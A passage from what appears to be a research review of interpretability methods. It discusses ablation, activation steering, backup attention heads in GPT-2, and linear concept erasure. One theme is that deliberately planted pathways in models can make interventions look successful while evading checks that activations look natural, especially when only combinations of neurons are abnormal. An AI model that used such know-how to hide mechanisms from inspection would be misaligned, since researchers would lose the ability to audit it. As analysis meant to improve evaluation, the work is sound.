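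Checking whether the altered activations look normal does not reliably distinguish genuine successes from those that depend on a planted pathway. On the gender task, the activations in planted-pathway successes were often closer to natural ones than those in genuine successes. A better test holds the later neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the margin disappears. This test usually separated the two kinds of success when individual neurons left their normal range. It was much less reliable for a fourth design, in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

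Another remedy penalizes the search for producing unnatural activations in later layers. In GPT-2, the penalty reduced the share of successes through planted pathways from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent on the gender task. But at least 92 percent of the restricted search's remaining successes still went through those pathways.

The objection applies less to ShortcutProbe, even though that method also optimizes its directions. The activations it alters feed only into the last layer, which just computes weighted sums, so there are no later units to switch on. Removing a head in the middle of a network could still switch on units in later layers.

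### Compensation by other components

Hidden pathways cause false alarms, but other components can also make a real effect look small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads normally help supply the name. The margin between the two names is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

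Gong and colleagues look for the backups by measuring the effect of removing each remaining head, both with the three main heads in place and without them, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact model. But the evaluator needs to know the main heads first. If the first ablation shows no effect because the backups compensate, the evaluator may never look for them.

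Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components do not switch on after an ablation, because they were already working against the removed one. They describe a component's contribution to the answer as

E(λ) = c + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the untouched model, 0 when the removed signal is neutral and −1 when it points to the opposite answer. Suppose c is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the untouched model and 1 once the signal is gone. It seems to have come to the rescue with 3 points, but it followed the same rule throughout.

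In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 directions had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main signal. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. This is good evidence that the response is gradual, at least on this task, though other smooth curves might fit too.

On either account, the total effect of an ablation can understate a component's role. The size of the effect also depends on the replacement value. Setting an activation to zero or to its average corresponds to a different λ for each prompt, so two evaluators who choose different replacements can get different results for the same component, as they can with black and grey masks. Testing several values of λ would show whether the conclusion depends on the value used.

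### Damage to the core feature

Erasing a direction can damage the core feature if the network represents that feature along a similar direction. Let u and v be the unit vectors for the bird and the water, with overlap ρ = u·v. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that removing everything along v leaves 1 − ρ² of the squared length of u. The bird's direction keeps √0.64 = 80 percent of its length if the overlap is 0.6, but only 44 percent if it is 0.9. Accuracy may then fall even if the model never used the water.

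A different linear edit can remove v and leave u intact if the two are not parallel. But it has to stretch the part of u that does not overlap with v back to full length. That part has length √(1 − ρ²), so the edit magnifies changes in the activations along it, including noise, by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or 2.3 times at an overlap of 0.9.

Methods for erasing concepts face this conflict in practice. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), earlier attempts to keep more task-relevant information gave up the guarantee that no linear classifier could recover the erased concept. *MANCE* (2026) limits the damage by keeping the edited activations close to natural ones. This could also make hidden pathways less likely, but the planted pathways showed that a model can work abnormally even when its activations look natural at the point of the edit.

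### From planted cues to learned ones

Most of these experiments made the cue or the pathway unusually easy to isolate. Gender predicted every label in the biographies, and Qwen's distractors were single numbers that the researchers could change. A cue from ordinary training may be weaker, overlap with core features and affect several layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) reports that shallow layers contribute mostly to encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly to losing the core one. Intervening on one layer may therefore address only part of the problem.

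Liu and Chen looked for hidden pathways in unmodified models and found that at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended heavily on later neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen, however, about 30 percent of the restricted search's successes on the verb task did so when the search excluded only a few directions. In models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 percent of the cases in which neurons left their range, but at most 2.6 percent of those in which only their combination was unnatural. The low rates in unmodified models therefore suggest that the first kind of pathway is uncommon there, but they provide almost no evidence about the second kind.

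*Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, proposes a test that does not need a planted cue. An explanation of a model's behaviour should predict that behaviour on new data where the proposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts no longer work. Suppose an evaluator finds a direction that seems to represent a scanner's noise. Removing it should lower accuracy at hospitals where the noise predicts the diagnosis and raise it at hospitals where relying on the noise causes errors. If accuracy falls at both, removing the direction has probably damaged the core feature.
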